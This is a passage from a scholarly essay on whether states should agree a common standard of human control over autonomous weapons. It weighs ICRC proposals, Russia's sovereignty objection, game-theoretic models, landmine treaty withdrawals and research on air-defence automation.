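Some of those rules set numerical limits. The 1907 rule on unanchored sea mines required them to become harmless within an hour. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, as the ICRC notes, exempts certain weapons that carry fewer than ten explosive submunitions, provided that each submunition is designed to find and attack a single object and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. Navies and armies with very different doctrines could apply these limits. But each rule covered only one kind of weapon, so neither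 is a precedent for a single number that applies to every autonomous weapon.

The ICRC combined general and specific rules in its December 2025 position paper. It would ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to attack people directly. For the rest it proposed:

- targeting only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, warships and missiles
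- limits on how long, over what area and on what scale the weapon operates
- use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time, or self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary

A ship's missile defence can meet all of these conditions in open water. The example that makes a common standard look impossible therefore meets one of the stricter standards proposed. It is a counterexample only to a rule that an operator must approve every shot, and the ICRC does not ask for such a rule.

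A government might argue that the ICRC's limits are too strict for land warfare. They would rule out sending an autonomous munition after a tank parked in a village, even if the expected harm to civilians was small and the only alternative was artillery. This is a good objection to one of the limits, but it doesn't show that states could never agree on a looser one.

### Who decides when less control is enough

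The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini share Russia's dislike of uniform models. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, they reject both extremes. One, suggested by the Dutch government, is that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. Under that standard, a Harpy NG, a newer version of the radar-hunting munition, could circle for up to nine hours while the enemy moved its radars next to a school. The other, a ban on all autonomy, would outlaw systems such as Israel's Iron Dome that shoot down incoming rockets.

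Amoroso and Tamburrini also do not think that supervision with a power of veto is the answer for every weapon. It works for missile defence, but weapons are getting faster, and people whose only task is to override a machine tend to trust it too much. The two start instead from what people are there to do. In their account, someone must be able to prevent a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, someone must be in a position to answer for a crime, and decisions about people's lives, bodies and property must remain with human beings. How much control this requires depends on the weapon and how soldiers use it.

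Boulanin and colleagues, who build on a classification by Amoroso and others, distinguish four levels of human involvement in choosing a target:

1. A person deliberates about the target before every use of force.
2. The system offers a list of targets and a person chooses from it.
3. The system selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. The system selects and attacks, and a person can veto or cancel.

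The levels are less distinct in practice. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if people approve the machine's proposals without scrutiny at the second or third level, the weapon is autonomous and only looks remote-controlled.

Russia also says that human control should vary, and concludes that each state should choose the forms it takes. Amoroso and Tamburrini would instead require a high level of control by default, because nobody can reliably predict how autonomous weapons will behave in a crowded and changing battle. They would allow less control only for particular weapons and uses, and only after states had agreed internationally that it was sufficient. A navy could still run its missile defence with only a human veto, but it would need an agreed exception.

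The proposal shows that variation between cases doesn't determine who should decide them. But it has a serious practical weakness: if exceptions require consensus, one hostile government could block an exception for another country's ships, just as a single state can block limits under the CCW's present procedure. Navies would be right to worry about that, so a treaty on these lines would probably have to list the obvious exceptions from the start.

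### Two lists of control measures

The two sides look much closer when they list specific measures. Boulanin and colleagues sort control measures into three groups: limits on the weapon itself, control of the environment where it operates, and arrangements that let people supervise it and intervene. The eight measures Russia gave the UN Secretary-General in 2024 overlap with much of this list.

| Measure | Boulanin and colleagues | Russia |
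|---|---|---|
| Limits on types of target | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on duration and area | Yes | Yes |
| Human intervention and deactivation | Yes | Yes |
| Testing and trained operators | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against faults | Yes, through fail-safe mechanisms | Yes, through reliability and fault tolerance |
| Keeping civilians out of the area | Yes, with barriers, warnings or exclusion zones | Not listed |
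| Control of production and disposal | Not a separate measure | Yes |

Russia's list differs in omitting control of the environment, which is often what makes a simple weapon safe to use. For example, a munition that can't tell a bus from a troop carrier poses little danger to civilians on a road that soldiers have closed to traffic. Boulanin and colleagues also insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace measures at the point of use, because someone has to judge the particular attack. Russia's list doesn't give those measures priority.

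These differences seem small enough for diplomats to negotiate. The harder disagreement is about how strict each measure has to be. Both lists contain a limit on duration, but the limit could be ten minutes or ten days. A government could adopt every measure in the table and set each one so loosely that it restrained nothing. If another government objected, Russia's position would be that the choice belonged to the state using the weapon. The two sides therefore largely agree on the methods of control but disagree about who may judge whether a state has applied them strictly enough.

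### An invented example with numbers

This example and its figures are invented. Two commanders use the same type of munition, which finds and attacks military vehicles without human approval. In tests, it mistook a civilian vehicle for a target 0.5% of the time.

One commander searches 400 square kilometres for six hours. About 200 civilian vehicles pass through the area every hour, and there are enough munitions to check each vehicle once. The other searches only 4 square kilometres of the same area for ten minutes. If traffic is spread evenly, a hundredth of it passes through the smaller area.

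| | Six-hour search | Ten-minute search |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 400 km² | 4 km² |
| Civilian vehicles | 200 × 6 = 1,200 | 200 × 1/100 × 1/6 ≈ 0.33 |
| Expected mistakes | 1,200 × 0.005 = 6 | 0.33 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0017 |

The six-hour search should lead to about six attacks on civilian vehicles. The ten-minute search would have to take place roughly 600 times before one mistake was likely. Even if the first commander sent a single munition, which can explode only once, there would be an over 99% chance that one of the 1,200 vehicles would set it off, unless it found a real target first.

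Both commanders limited the type of target, the area and the time, and both used a tested weapon and trained crews. Their missions look the same on a list of control measures, although one is 3,600 times as dangerous to civilian traffic as the other. Better technology wouldn't easily close that gap. To make the six-hour search as safe as the ten-minute one, the munition's error rate would have to fall from one in 200 to one in 720,000.

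Existing law may already separate the two missions without a new shared threshold. The ICRC considers activating such a weapon an indiscriminate attack if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. It also holds that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and time in which it is active. On this reading, the six-hour search is plainly unlawful, and the ten-minute search is probably lawful if the commander has also checked what stands near the road.

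Other lawyers may not accept this reading. A government could treat the six mistakes as incidental harm, like damage from shells that miss, and weigh them against the military advantage of destroying an enemy column. It would then decide each case for itself.

Even the ICRC's test does not settle the cases in between. Suppose a third commander searches 40 square kilometres for one hour. About 20 civilian vehicles pass, and the chance of at least one mistake is a little under 10%. Two conscientious legal advisers could disagree about whether a commander should "reasonably expect" such a mistake. Most disputes between governments would probably concern missions like this one, where a shared threshold would be most useful.

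A maximum number of expected mistakes would be a poor threshold. The 0.5% comes from tests, and the enemy will try to make the battlefield unlike the tests. Mistakes are also correlated. If a common delivery van resembles a troop carrier, the munition may attack every van of that model it encounters. A government could treat the permitted number as a licence to hit that many civilians.

Limits on area, time and civilian traffic are cruder, but they don't depend on trusting the attacker's test results, and outsiders have a better chance of checking compliance after a strike. They also reduce the number of possible strikes a commander has to consider beforehand. An officer can watch a short stretch of road for ten minutes but can't properly assess 1,200 vehicles over six hours.

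### Direct and indirect control

Delegates debated missions like these, without using figures, at the online consultation of May 2025. The chair asked whether someone must always directly control or oversee a weapon while it selects and attacks a target, or whether people can control it indirectly, such as through earlier decisions.

Varella reports that Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. France wanted control during development and programming, and when commanders set a mission's rules and its limits in time, space and objectives. It added that an operator must be able to monitor the system's reliability during deployment, and that some situations call for more direct control, such as switching the weapon off when feasible. Austria held that people need control both in development and during an attack. It described indirect control as a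 different quality of control, and did not think it had to come before the attack.

Human Rights Watch objected that nobody had made clear what "direct" and "indirect" meant. It also argued that neither label was a good guide to the quality of control. A switch that stops the weapon is useful only if the operator has time to press it, and advance limits become less useful the earlier people set them. In 2016 Human Rights Watch had already asked for control over individual attacks, not just over whole operations. In 2025 it said that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, "not long before".

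Read strictly, this would rule out the ship's missile defence, where nobody has time to think about each missile. But whether it does depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC says an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because a strike can then follow without further human action. If so, someone who thinks carefully just before activation is exercising judgement at the time of the attack. The important question is then how long the weapon keeps searching. In the invented example, what the commander of the ten-minute search knew about the road at launch is probably still true when the search ends, but after six hours a market may have opened beside the road.

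So indirect control can be nearly as good as direct control when little can change between activation and the strike, but it gets worse as that interval grows. This supports Germany and France's objection to a rule that always requires direct control, and Human Rights Watch's point about timing. It does not support the idea that any limit set in advance is good enough.

### Whether "context-appropriate" restores the discretion

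The compromise phrase in the Geneva drafts, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", allows the necessary control to vary, but it could also bring back the discretion that supporters of a common standard wanted to limit. The commander of the six-hour search could say that no further control was appropriate in that context, and State Z could say the same about its programming. South Korea, which agreed that new rules are needed, worried in May 2025 that people could interpret such terms in many ways. According to Varella, it asked for a footnote or a one-page explanation if the phrase stayed in the text. Austria suggested an annex with examples of good practice.

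Whether the phrase restores discretion depends on what a treaty says about context. Ireland listed several factors and explained how the most important ones change the requirement. It said that a system on the open sea might need less direct control than one in a city, and that people must exercise more judgement where targets are harder to tell apart from civilians. It also said that systems which fail to meet the requirement should be prohibited. A state that accepted these terms would struggle to defend the six-hour search, which involved heavy civilian traffic and a munition known to confuse one vehicle with another.

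France's answer gives commanders more discretion. France said they should consider the characteristics of the system, the environment, the targets and the mission plan, and that compliance would depend on the quality of the limits they set. Both commanders in the example set limits. Another government would need some agreed idea of what good limits are before it could say that one commander's were poor.

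Human Rights Watch identified the main risk when it said that the level of human control should determine whether a context is appropriate, "not the other way around". Suppose the enemy jams the radio link to a munition over a town. One could argue that less control is appropriate because direct control is impossible, but this lets the difficulties of war lower the standard. One could instead argue that using the munition over a town requires a certain level of control, so nobody may use it there if jamming prevents that control. Boulanin and colleagues come closer to the second view, because they treat likely jamming as a reason to tighten other limits, such as those on targets.

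The law of war already contains terms that depend on context. Several CCW protocols define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A planner with a week to prepare can take precautions that are not feasible for a commander under fire. Other states can still argue that a commander failed to take a feasible precaution, and the commander's own opinion does not settle the matter. "Context-appropriate" could work in the same way, provided a treaty makes clear that the user's view is not final and gives critics something specific to cite.

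The measures attached to the phrase therefore matter more than the phrase itself. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written shortly before the group's last session, the ICRC urged states to keep the detailed measures that the draft listed under human judgement and control, and to restore an earlier restriction to targets that are military by nature. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then and a civilian vehicle again by the afternoon, but a tank's status seldom changes in that way. Under such a restriction, a government that used an autonomous munition against buses could not defend itself by saying that its level of control suited the context.

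## The claim that outside limits would weaken defence

The fourth premise of the sovereignty objection is that outside limits would harm a country's legitimate defence. A defence ministry that sets its own standard can lower it in an emergency, for example when an enemy learns to jam its drones. A ministry bound by a treaty might have to choose between breaking it and losing a battle. A government could therefore keep people closely involved in every attack, intend to continue doing so, and still think it reckless to commit to an international benchmark.

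Russia made this objection in general terms in November 2024, after voting against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons for the second year running. According to the Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the Russian delegate opposed "any artificial prohibitions" on developing and using such weapons and praised the Geneva talks for balancing humanitarian concerns with "legitimate defense interests".

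### Self-defence, jamming and speed

The UN Charter recognises every state's right to use force in self-defence against an armed attack, but international humanitarian law still limits how the state fights. Those limits apply to the victim of an invasion as much as to the invader. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a weapon already prohibited by treaty or custom does not become lawful because a state uses it in self-defence. So a government can't cite self-defence to escape a limit it has accepted.

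Self-defence is a better reason for refusing the limit in the first place. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, supports binding regulation but gives a fair account of the military attractions of autonomy. One person can operate dozens or even hundreds of autonomous weapons, which matters a great deal to a small country with a large and hostile neighbour. But the neighbour can use the same weapons to invade, so a treaty could not exempt weapons for "legitimate defence" as a separate type.

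Jamming is the most concrete security objection. A weapon that depends on an operator's radio link stops working properly when an enemy cuts the link, as both armies in Ukraine try to do every day. The link can also reveal the weapon's position, and an enemy may be able to hijack it. If a treaty required a live link for every attack, an enemy would know exactly what to disable.

This is a good argument against requiring a live link, but not against limits on area and time, which work without one. Those limits would rule out a long search over a busy area. Losing that option would be a real military disadvantage, and a government that considers it too great could argue for a looser limit.

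Removing the human operator also gives an enemy new ways to interfere with a weapon. Sauer notes that Iran apparently captured an American drone in 2011 by feeding it false satellite-navigation signals, and that a few strips of reflective tape on a stop sign could fool a self-driving car's image recognition. Image recognition has improved since he wrote, but enemies have good reason to keep looking for new tricks.

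Sauer thinks speed is arguably the main motive for autonomy, because a remote operator's command always arrives with some delay. But even he would make an exception for a ship's missile defence, where seconds matter most. He thinks a frigate's crew might acceptably rely on autonomous fire to survive an overwhelming attack, even if some of the attacking aircraft had people on board.

### Software that can change after inspection

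A government might accept a limit if it could be sure that its rivals obeyed the same one. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for counting nuclear weapons, and a later treaty counted tanks and other conventional arms in Europe. Sauer points out that counting doesn't work for limits on autonomy, because nobody can tell by looking at a weapon how much it depends on a human operator. Two drones may look identical and run different software. Even if inspectors could read a drone's code, they could not know what software the army would install after the inspection.

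This is a serious problem for any treaty that forbids a capability, such as an autonomous mode. A benchmark for human control could instead regulate how armies use their weapons, and some uses leave evidence. Wreckage and video may show what a munition hit, and perhaps how far and how long it flew. Investigators would find it much harder to establish whether a person approved the strike, because usually only the attacker's records would show this. Lack of verification is therefore a stronger objection to requiring human approval than to limiting targets, areas and time.

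States already accept rules that nobody can verify in advance. Whether an attack is proportionate depends partly on what the commander expected, which no foreign inspector can observe. A sceptic could reply that an army gains little by secretly breaking the proportionality rule but might win a battle by secretly loosening human control. If so, the difficulty of verifying rules on human control matters because armies would have a strong incentive to break them.

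Sauer would replace counting with a rule about which decisions people make, especially when a weapon selects and attacks a target. He would set minimum standards for designing weapons so that people can control them, and the supervision required would depend on the mission and the target. States could share case studies of specific weapons to develop a common understanding of what control involves. This would clarify what compliance means, but an army could not learn from it whether another army was complying. Sauer proposes no system of inspection, so his solution relies on states having their own reasons to comply.

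### Fairness and status

Some governments, including India's, suspect that states with advanced technology will write rules that keep other states at a disadvantage. According to Sauer, India also sees autonomy as a chance to close the gap with high-tech militaries. Russia complained in 2017 that the treaty on cluster munitions defined the weapon to suit states that wanted to keep a military and technical advantage.

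Russia's complaint has some merit. European manufacturers made sensor-guided shells of the kind that the treaty exempts, while countries with cheaper, older stocks had to give up more. But the exemption also has a humanitarian reason, since these shells leave fewer unexploded bomblets. Russia had also chosen not to join the negotiations. A standard of human control could create a similar inequality if it required expensive jam-resistant radio links. Limits on a weapon's search area and duration would be fairer because any army can afford them.

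The opposite complaint is that countries without autonomous weapons can vote for strict rules without giving anything up. The PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a sympathetic account of the Russian position from a Moscow think tank, notes that only a few states develop or use highly automated military systems, and that other states' views of the systems' usefulness are often "of theoretical rather than practical nature". Countries without such weapons do give up less under strict rules, but the weapons may also be used on their territory. Their lack of such weapons is a reason to listen to armies that have them, but not to let those armies decide alone.

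Russia argues both that advanced states are too self-interested to write the rules and that unarmed states are too inexperienced. Together, these complaints exclude almost every state, so a government that makes both needs to explain whose rules it would consider fair.

Some scholars of Russian foreign policy think status partly explains why Russia opposed every kind of new limit on military AI, including a voluntary code of conduct. They find this opposition puzzling because analysts generally place Russia behind the United States and China in military AI, and a country that expects to lose a race often has reason to want limits on it. In their view, Russia's leaders see their country as a great power in a world with several centres of power, and they expect an equal part in writing its rules.

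The evidence comes from a close reading of Russia's foreign-policy documents and its written papers and recorded speeches in Geneva from 2014 to March 2022. Russia's concerns were at least as much about who writes the rules as about what a weapon can do. In 2018 it asked for "equitable geographical representation" among the experts who would help define autonomous weapons. Its delegates had once accepted that "meaningful human control" might be a useful concept, but by 2019 they were warning that it could serve narrow national interests.

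This kind of reading can show that Russia's statements fit its self-image, but not that the self-image caused them. A state that only wanted to avoid limits might say the same things because they sound respectable. A country that is behind in military AI may also oppose a treaty because it fears that the treaty would lock in the gap, or that the leading countries would ignore it. Status is probably one motive among several. It can help explain why Russia might resist a text from Austria that it would accept if it had helped to write it, but it doesn't justify the resistance, because a state's wish to be recognised as an equal has no bearing on how much control a weapon needs.

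### A choice between two states

The argument about defence depends on what each side expects its rival to do. In a simple model with invented numbers, two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to keep strict human control over their autonomous weapons or loosen it. A state that loosens control alone gains a military advantage worth 3, and its rival loses 3. If both loosen control, their advantages cancel out. Loosening control also creates a risk of accidents and unwanted escalation, which would harm both states. The expected harm to each is *r* if one state loosens control and a larger amount, *R*, if both do.

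The table gives A's result for each combination of choices. B's results are the mirror image.

| Choices | A's result | Low risk (*r* = 1, *R* = 3) | High risk (*r* = 4, *R* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep strict control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A loosens control | 3 − *r* | 2 | −1 |
| Only B loosens control | −3 − *r* | −4 | −7 |
| Both loosen control | −*R* | −3 | −5 |

If the risk is low, A does better by loosening control whatever B does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if B keeps strict control, and −3 instead of −4 if B doesn't. B reasons the same way, so both loosen control and end up with −3, although both could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. National discretion leaves both states worse off here, even by their own selfish standards. A treaty could prevent this, but each state would still gain by secretly breaking it, so they would need a way to detect or punish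 cheating.

If the risk is high, A prefers strict control as long as B keeps it too, because 0 is better than −1. A loosens control only if it expects B to do so, because −5 is better than −7. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which neither state wants to cheat a partner it trusts. With these numbers, A should keep strict control if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. A shared standard, published procedures and regular contact between armies might create that confidence.

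The two cases differ in whether the advantage of loosening control alone outweighs the risk to the state that does it. That advantage may not last long. Sauer expects autonomy to spread quickly because software costs almost nothing to copy and can be stolen. When he wrote, 38 countries already owned armed drones. If B can copy A's system within months, A gets its payoff of 2 only briefly before both states get −3.

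Changeable software makes it easier for A to cheat, but it also lets B respond quickly with an update of its own. A state that keeps a tested autonomous mode in reserve has less to fear from a rival's cheating, so it can keep strict control for longer. However, its rival may mistake the reserve for preparation to cheat.

A government could also reject the assumption that loosening control is risky. Russia's delegate said in 2024 that autonomous weapons could be much more effective than human operators and reduce "the likelihood of errors and miscalculations". If that were true of an entire arsenal, *R* would be zero or negative, and two states that both loosened control would be no worse off. The model also leaves out civilians, who may suffer from loose control even when both governments are satisfied.

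### How large the risk of escalation is

Sauer argues that the risk outweighs the military benefits, and that regulation therefore serves the great powers' own interests. He is mainly concerned that autonomous systems on opposite sides could react to each other faster than people can follow. Trading algorithms have caused sudden "flash crashes" in financial markets by interacting in ways nobody intended. Market regulators can contain some of the damage, but there is no regulator to do the same between two hostile fleets.

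He also cites a wargame run by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which players set their forces to "full auto" to signal resolve. In one case the systems responded to an unanticipated situation with force that the players had not intended to use. His best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when an early-warning satellite reported several American nuclear missile launches. Petrov correctly suspected a false alarm, partly because he didn't fully trust the system. A fully automated system might have passed the warning on as real.

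This evidence doesn't establish how large the risk is. A market is only loosely like a battlefield, and one wargame and one sensible officer are a small sample. People also make terrible mistakes under pressure. In 1988, an American cruiser's crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. But the mechanism Sauer describes is plausible, and it endangers the state that loosens control as well as its enemy. A government that relies on the low-risk column of the table can't safely test that assumption in advance.

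Sauer also calls regulation imperative for a reason that does not depend on escalation. He argues that letting an algorithm decide to kill people, whether soldiers or civilians, violates their dignity by treating them as data points. Military advantage does not answer this objection. But a government that doesn't share his view of dignity will not accept a benchmark because of it, so the argument about risk is more likely to persuade states that resist regulation.

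Sauer considers regulation feasible if states first agree on common language about human control, then compare real cases, and finally work out requirements that vary with the weapon and its surroundings. By 2026 states had made some progress on each step, with an agreed definition, UNIDIR's workshops on fictional cases and the compromise wording on context. Sauer also thought the CCW would probably produce at most a political declaration or a list of good practices, and so far he has been right. In November 2026 the CCW's review conference fell short of a treaty mandate because of American and Russian opposition, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

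He hoped that public opinion would supply the missing political will. In a 2018 survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61% of respondents across the countries polled opposed autonomous weapons, including 52% in the United States, 59% in China and 60% in Russia. A later European survey found the least opposition in Finland, at 60%, and the most in Ireland, at 81%. Finland has a long border with Russia, while Ireland is an island in the Atlantic, and Finland's later decision on landmines suggests that this difference in location helps explain the gap.

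### Blinding lasers

In 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. They did so under the same consensus rule that now lets objectors in Geneva block new limits. The United States, Russia and China all joined the protocol, which shows that great powers can accept a common limit on a new weapon before armies have used it widely.

The protocol on blinding lasers shows much less about limits that would weaken a military. Sauer calls these lasers an "exotic niche capability" that states could give up without expecting to lose much militarily, and he thinks autonomy is far more valuable. The protocol also lets armies keep useful lasers, such as those that measure distances and guide weapons, even if these sometimes blind someone incidentally.

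The protocol on blinding laser weapons is relevant to human control because it is narrow. It let states prohibit some lasers without banning them all, and they could likewise limit particular uses of autonomy while keeping missile defence. The protocol has no inspection system. States could accept this because they had little to gain by cheating, which may not be true of autonomous weapons.

The PIR Center describes a stricter test for new restrictions on a weapon, which requires clear evidence that its use is so destructive that it can never comply with the core principles of humanitarian law. Few weapons could be restricted under that test, since an army can use almost any weapon lawfully in an empty desert. The test also suits bans on weapons better than standards for their use. A rule on human control would be meant to ensure that weapons capable of lawful use are used lawfully.

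### Treaties without the major powers

By the mid-1990s, CCW talks had produced only modest limits on landmines because they needed the agreement of states that used mines heavily, a problem that talks on autonomous weapons also face now. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed in December 1997, and the treaty entered into force in March 1999.

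The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and the American Society of International Law also lists India and Israel among the states that have not joined. Washington argued that it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula. The treaty nevertheless seems to have influenced some of these countries. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States used the banned mines only once in the decades after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002. It produced no new ones and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024.

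It is hard to know how much of this restraint the treaty caused, since American forces may not have needed mines in the wars they fought. The restraint was also reversible, as the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, showed in December 2025 when he ordered a new policy that removed geographical limits on the use of mines. Russia has shown even less restraint. Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted by Global Rift, says that Russia has used the mines extensively since 2014 and that their mass use since 2022 has given Russia an advantage.

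The treaty's members did much more. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total. A treaty without the major powers can therefore protect many people, but it can't reassure a member whose most dangerous neighbour hasn't joined.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions followed the same route, and the PIR Center regards it as a bad precedent that would fragment disarmament if states repeated it for autonomous weapons. Lithuania, the first country to leave the convention, gave a different reason for doubt. In its withdrawal notice, circulated by the United Nations (2024), it said that its security now required "a full spectrum of defensive tools, including cluster munitions". The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, and the convention's *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania’s effective withdrawal* (2025) called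 it unprecedented.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

Five countries then gave notice within a few months that they were leaving the landmine treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months after the country gave notice.

| Country | Notice of withdrawal | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
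| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) gives the reasons of four of them. The ministers said the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". They also argued, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland to withdraw from landmine ban, citing border security concerns* (2026), that Russia's continued use of banned weapons put them at a disadvantage. They were keeping strict limits while their rival did not, which is the worst result in the payoff table for the state that holds back.

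Finland made the most specific military case. Its Defence Forces concluded that mines would slow an attacker, reduce Finnish casualties and be simple for conscripts to use, The Barents Observer reported. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, October 2026) describes the country's moves to restart production. Poland wants to be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat emerges, according to Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026).

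These withdrawals are the best evidence for the premise about defence. The treaty's rule is very close to a requirement of human control, since it still allows mines that a soldier detonates. The five governments that withdrew are democracies that had supported humanitarian disarmament, but when the threat grew, they decided they needed mines that detonate without a soldier's command.

Some evidence weighs against this claim. Estonia's defence minister said in March 2025 that his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines (Euronews, 2025), so Estonia left the treaty to gain the option of using them and to show solidarity. According to an analysis on ReliefWeb, a UN humanitarian information service, the withdrawals served more to signal resolve than to add a new means of defence, and mines might harm the countries' own citizens more than their enemies. Norway, which also borders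 Russia, has not withdrawn. By December 2026 the treaty still had 162 parties.

The five governments left one absolute ban that they considered too burdensome, which is a much smaller step than rejecting common standards or claiming to be the only judges of their own conduct. The ministers promised to remain committed to humanitarian law, and the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* says that Finland will keep its other obligations.

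Countries' ability to leave a treaty weakens the argument that joining one means giving up a means of defence for good. But the Mine Ban Treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is at war, which is often when a country discovers how much it needs a weapon. Ukraine tried to get around this in July 2025 by announcing that it would "suspend" the treaty. Abramson reports that the other parties responded in December that the treaty does not allow suspension. A government that expects to be invaded has good reason to worry about being unable to withdraw once war begins.

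A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons could reduce this danger. The landmine treaty forbids its members to use mines "under any circumstances", whatever the enemy does. Under Article 7 of the CCW, however, parties to a protocol remain bound towards one another but generally owe its obligations to an outsider only if the outsider accepts and applies them too. Unless negotiators changed this rule, a country that had joined a protocol on human control could loosen its control if attacked by a country that had refused the protocol, though the ordinary rules on attack would still apply. Civilians would lose some protection in the wars where they might need it most, but the defending state would not have to fight under limits that its attacker had rejected.

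## What national discretion has produced in practice

States have never agreed on a benchmark for human control, so the sovereignty objection defends the existing arrangement. For more than forty years, armies have bought and used weapons with autonomous functions under whatever rules their own governments chose. That record is the closest thing to a test of how well national discretion works, though it can't settle who ought to decide.

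### Norms that nobody negotiated

Most research on this record comes from a group of political scientists around Ingvild Bode at the University of Southern Denmark. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) argue that militaries create norms simply by using weapons, often before diplomats have agreed on anything. They define a norm as a shared understanding of what is appropriate. A norm in this sense is weaker than customary law because states have not accepted the practice as law. One of their examples is armed drones, which no treaty bans. Once some states had drones, those states began to treat targeted killing as an acceptable use of force, a large departure from earlier understandings.

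Engineers make some of the important choices. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone has to decide how broad a weapon's target profile should be. A broad profile makes the weapon less likely to miss a real target, but it also covers more objects that nobody wants to hit. Setting the profile therefore means deciding how much risk civilians should bear, and that decision may never be discussed outside the design office. Designers also make assumptions about how far operators will trust the machine, which become standard practice after an army has trained with the weapon for years.

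National discretion may leave states that buy weapons with less choice than states that design them. By 2017, the makers of Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships against missiles, had produced more than 850 for over twenty states. A navy that buys one can write its own rules for switching it on, but it can't give its crew more time to think than the design allows. The seller therefore determines much of the buyer's standard of human control.

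It is harder to show that practice shapes what people find acceptable. The best evidence is that both sides of the Geneva debate have treated existing weapons as a guide. American delegates cited Phalanx and the Aegis naval combat system as models of appropriate interaction between people and machines, according to Bode and colleagues. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. But a simpler explanation is that these weapons mostly shoot down missiles and rockets under tight limits, and both sides judged them on their merits.

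### Air defence and the six-second decision

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, think both sides judged too generously. They compiled a catalogue of 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated, using manufacturers' brochures, ministry statements, think-tank reports and the press. They described each system's autonomous functions in words rather than coding them on a scale, so the catalogue can't measure how much control has declined. Where figures were available, it does include how quickly a system can fire after detecting a target in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators.

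The reported reaction time is about six seconds for several short-range systems, including the Crotale, the Goalkeeper and Russia's Pantsir-S1. Russia's longer-range S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. People involved in designing an Indian missile defence system have said that it may need a human only to abort an interception. Bode and Watts found that operators went from actively controlling the systems to supervising them, mostly in small steps over successive upgrades.

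They argue that an operator needs three things to have meaningful control over a particular attack:

- an understanding of how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses
- enough knowledge of the situation
- the ability to question the machine's choice instead of trusting it too much

In their judgement, operators of modern air defences often lack some of these.

Six seconds is too short to deliberate about a target, so a human veto provides very little protection. Nearly all the protection comes from the limits that the crew set beforehand.

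Bode and Watts also studied accidents, including the American cruiser *Vincennes*'s shooting down of an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the *Stark*, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The *Stark*'s captain had observed the jet for an hour without firing. The United States then loosened its rules of engagement in the region. The *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats when its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The nearby frigate *Sides* had the same radar data but no Aegis, and its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a warplane.

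This comparison is suggestive, but the *Vincennes* was in a gunfight, which would strain any crew's judgement, so it is hard to say how much the automated system contributed. People decided to fire, so a rule that only required human approval would have changed nothing. The looser rules of engagement are more relevant to the sovereignty objection. Washington loosened its own rules to protect its sailors, as a responsible government might, and this put the people on a foreign airliner at greater risk.

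### Loitering munitions

Two years later, Bode and Watts used the same method to study 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired, and the results were more mixed. Because most manufacturers advertised operator approval, Bode and Watts concluded that direct, real-time human control over targeting was "a widely accepted principle".

No treaty required operator approval, yet companies in many countries adopted it, or at least advertised it. This is probably the best evidence in the research for the sovereignty side.

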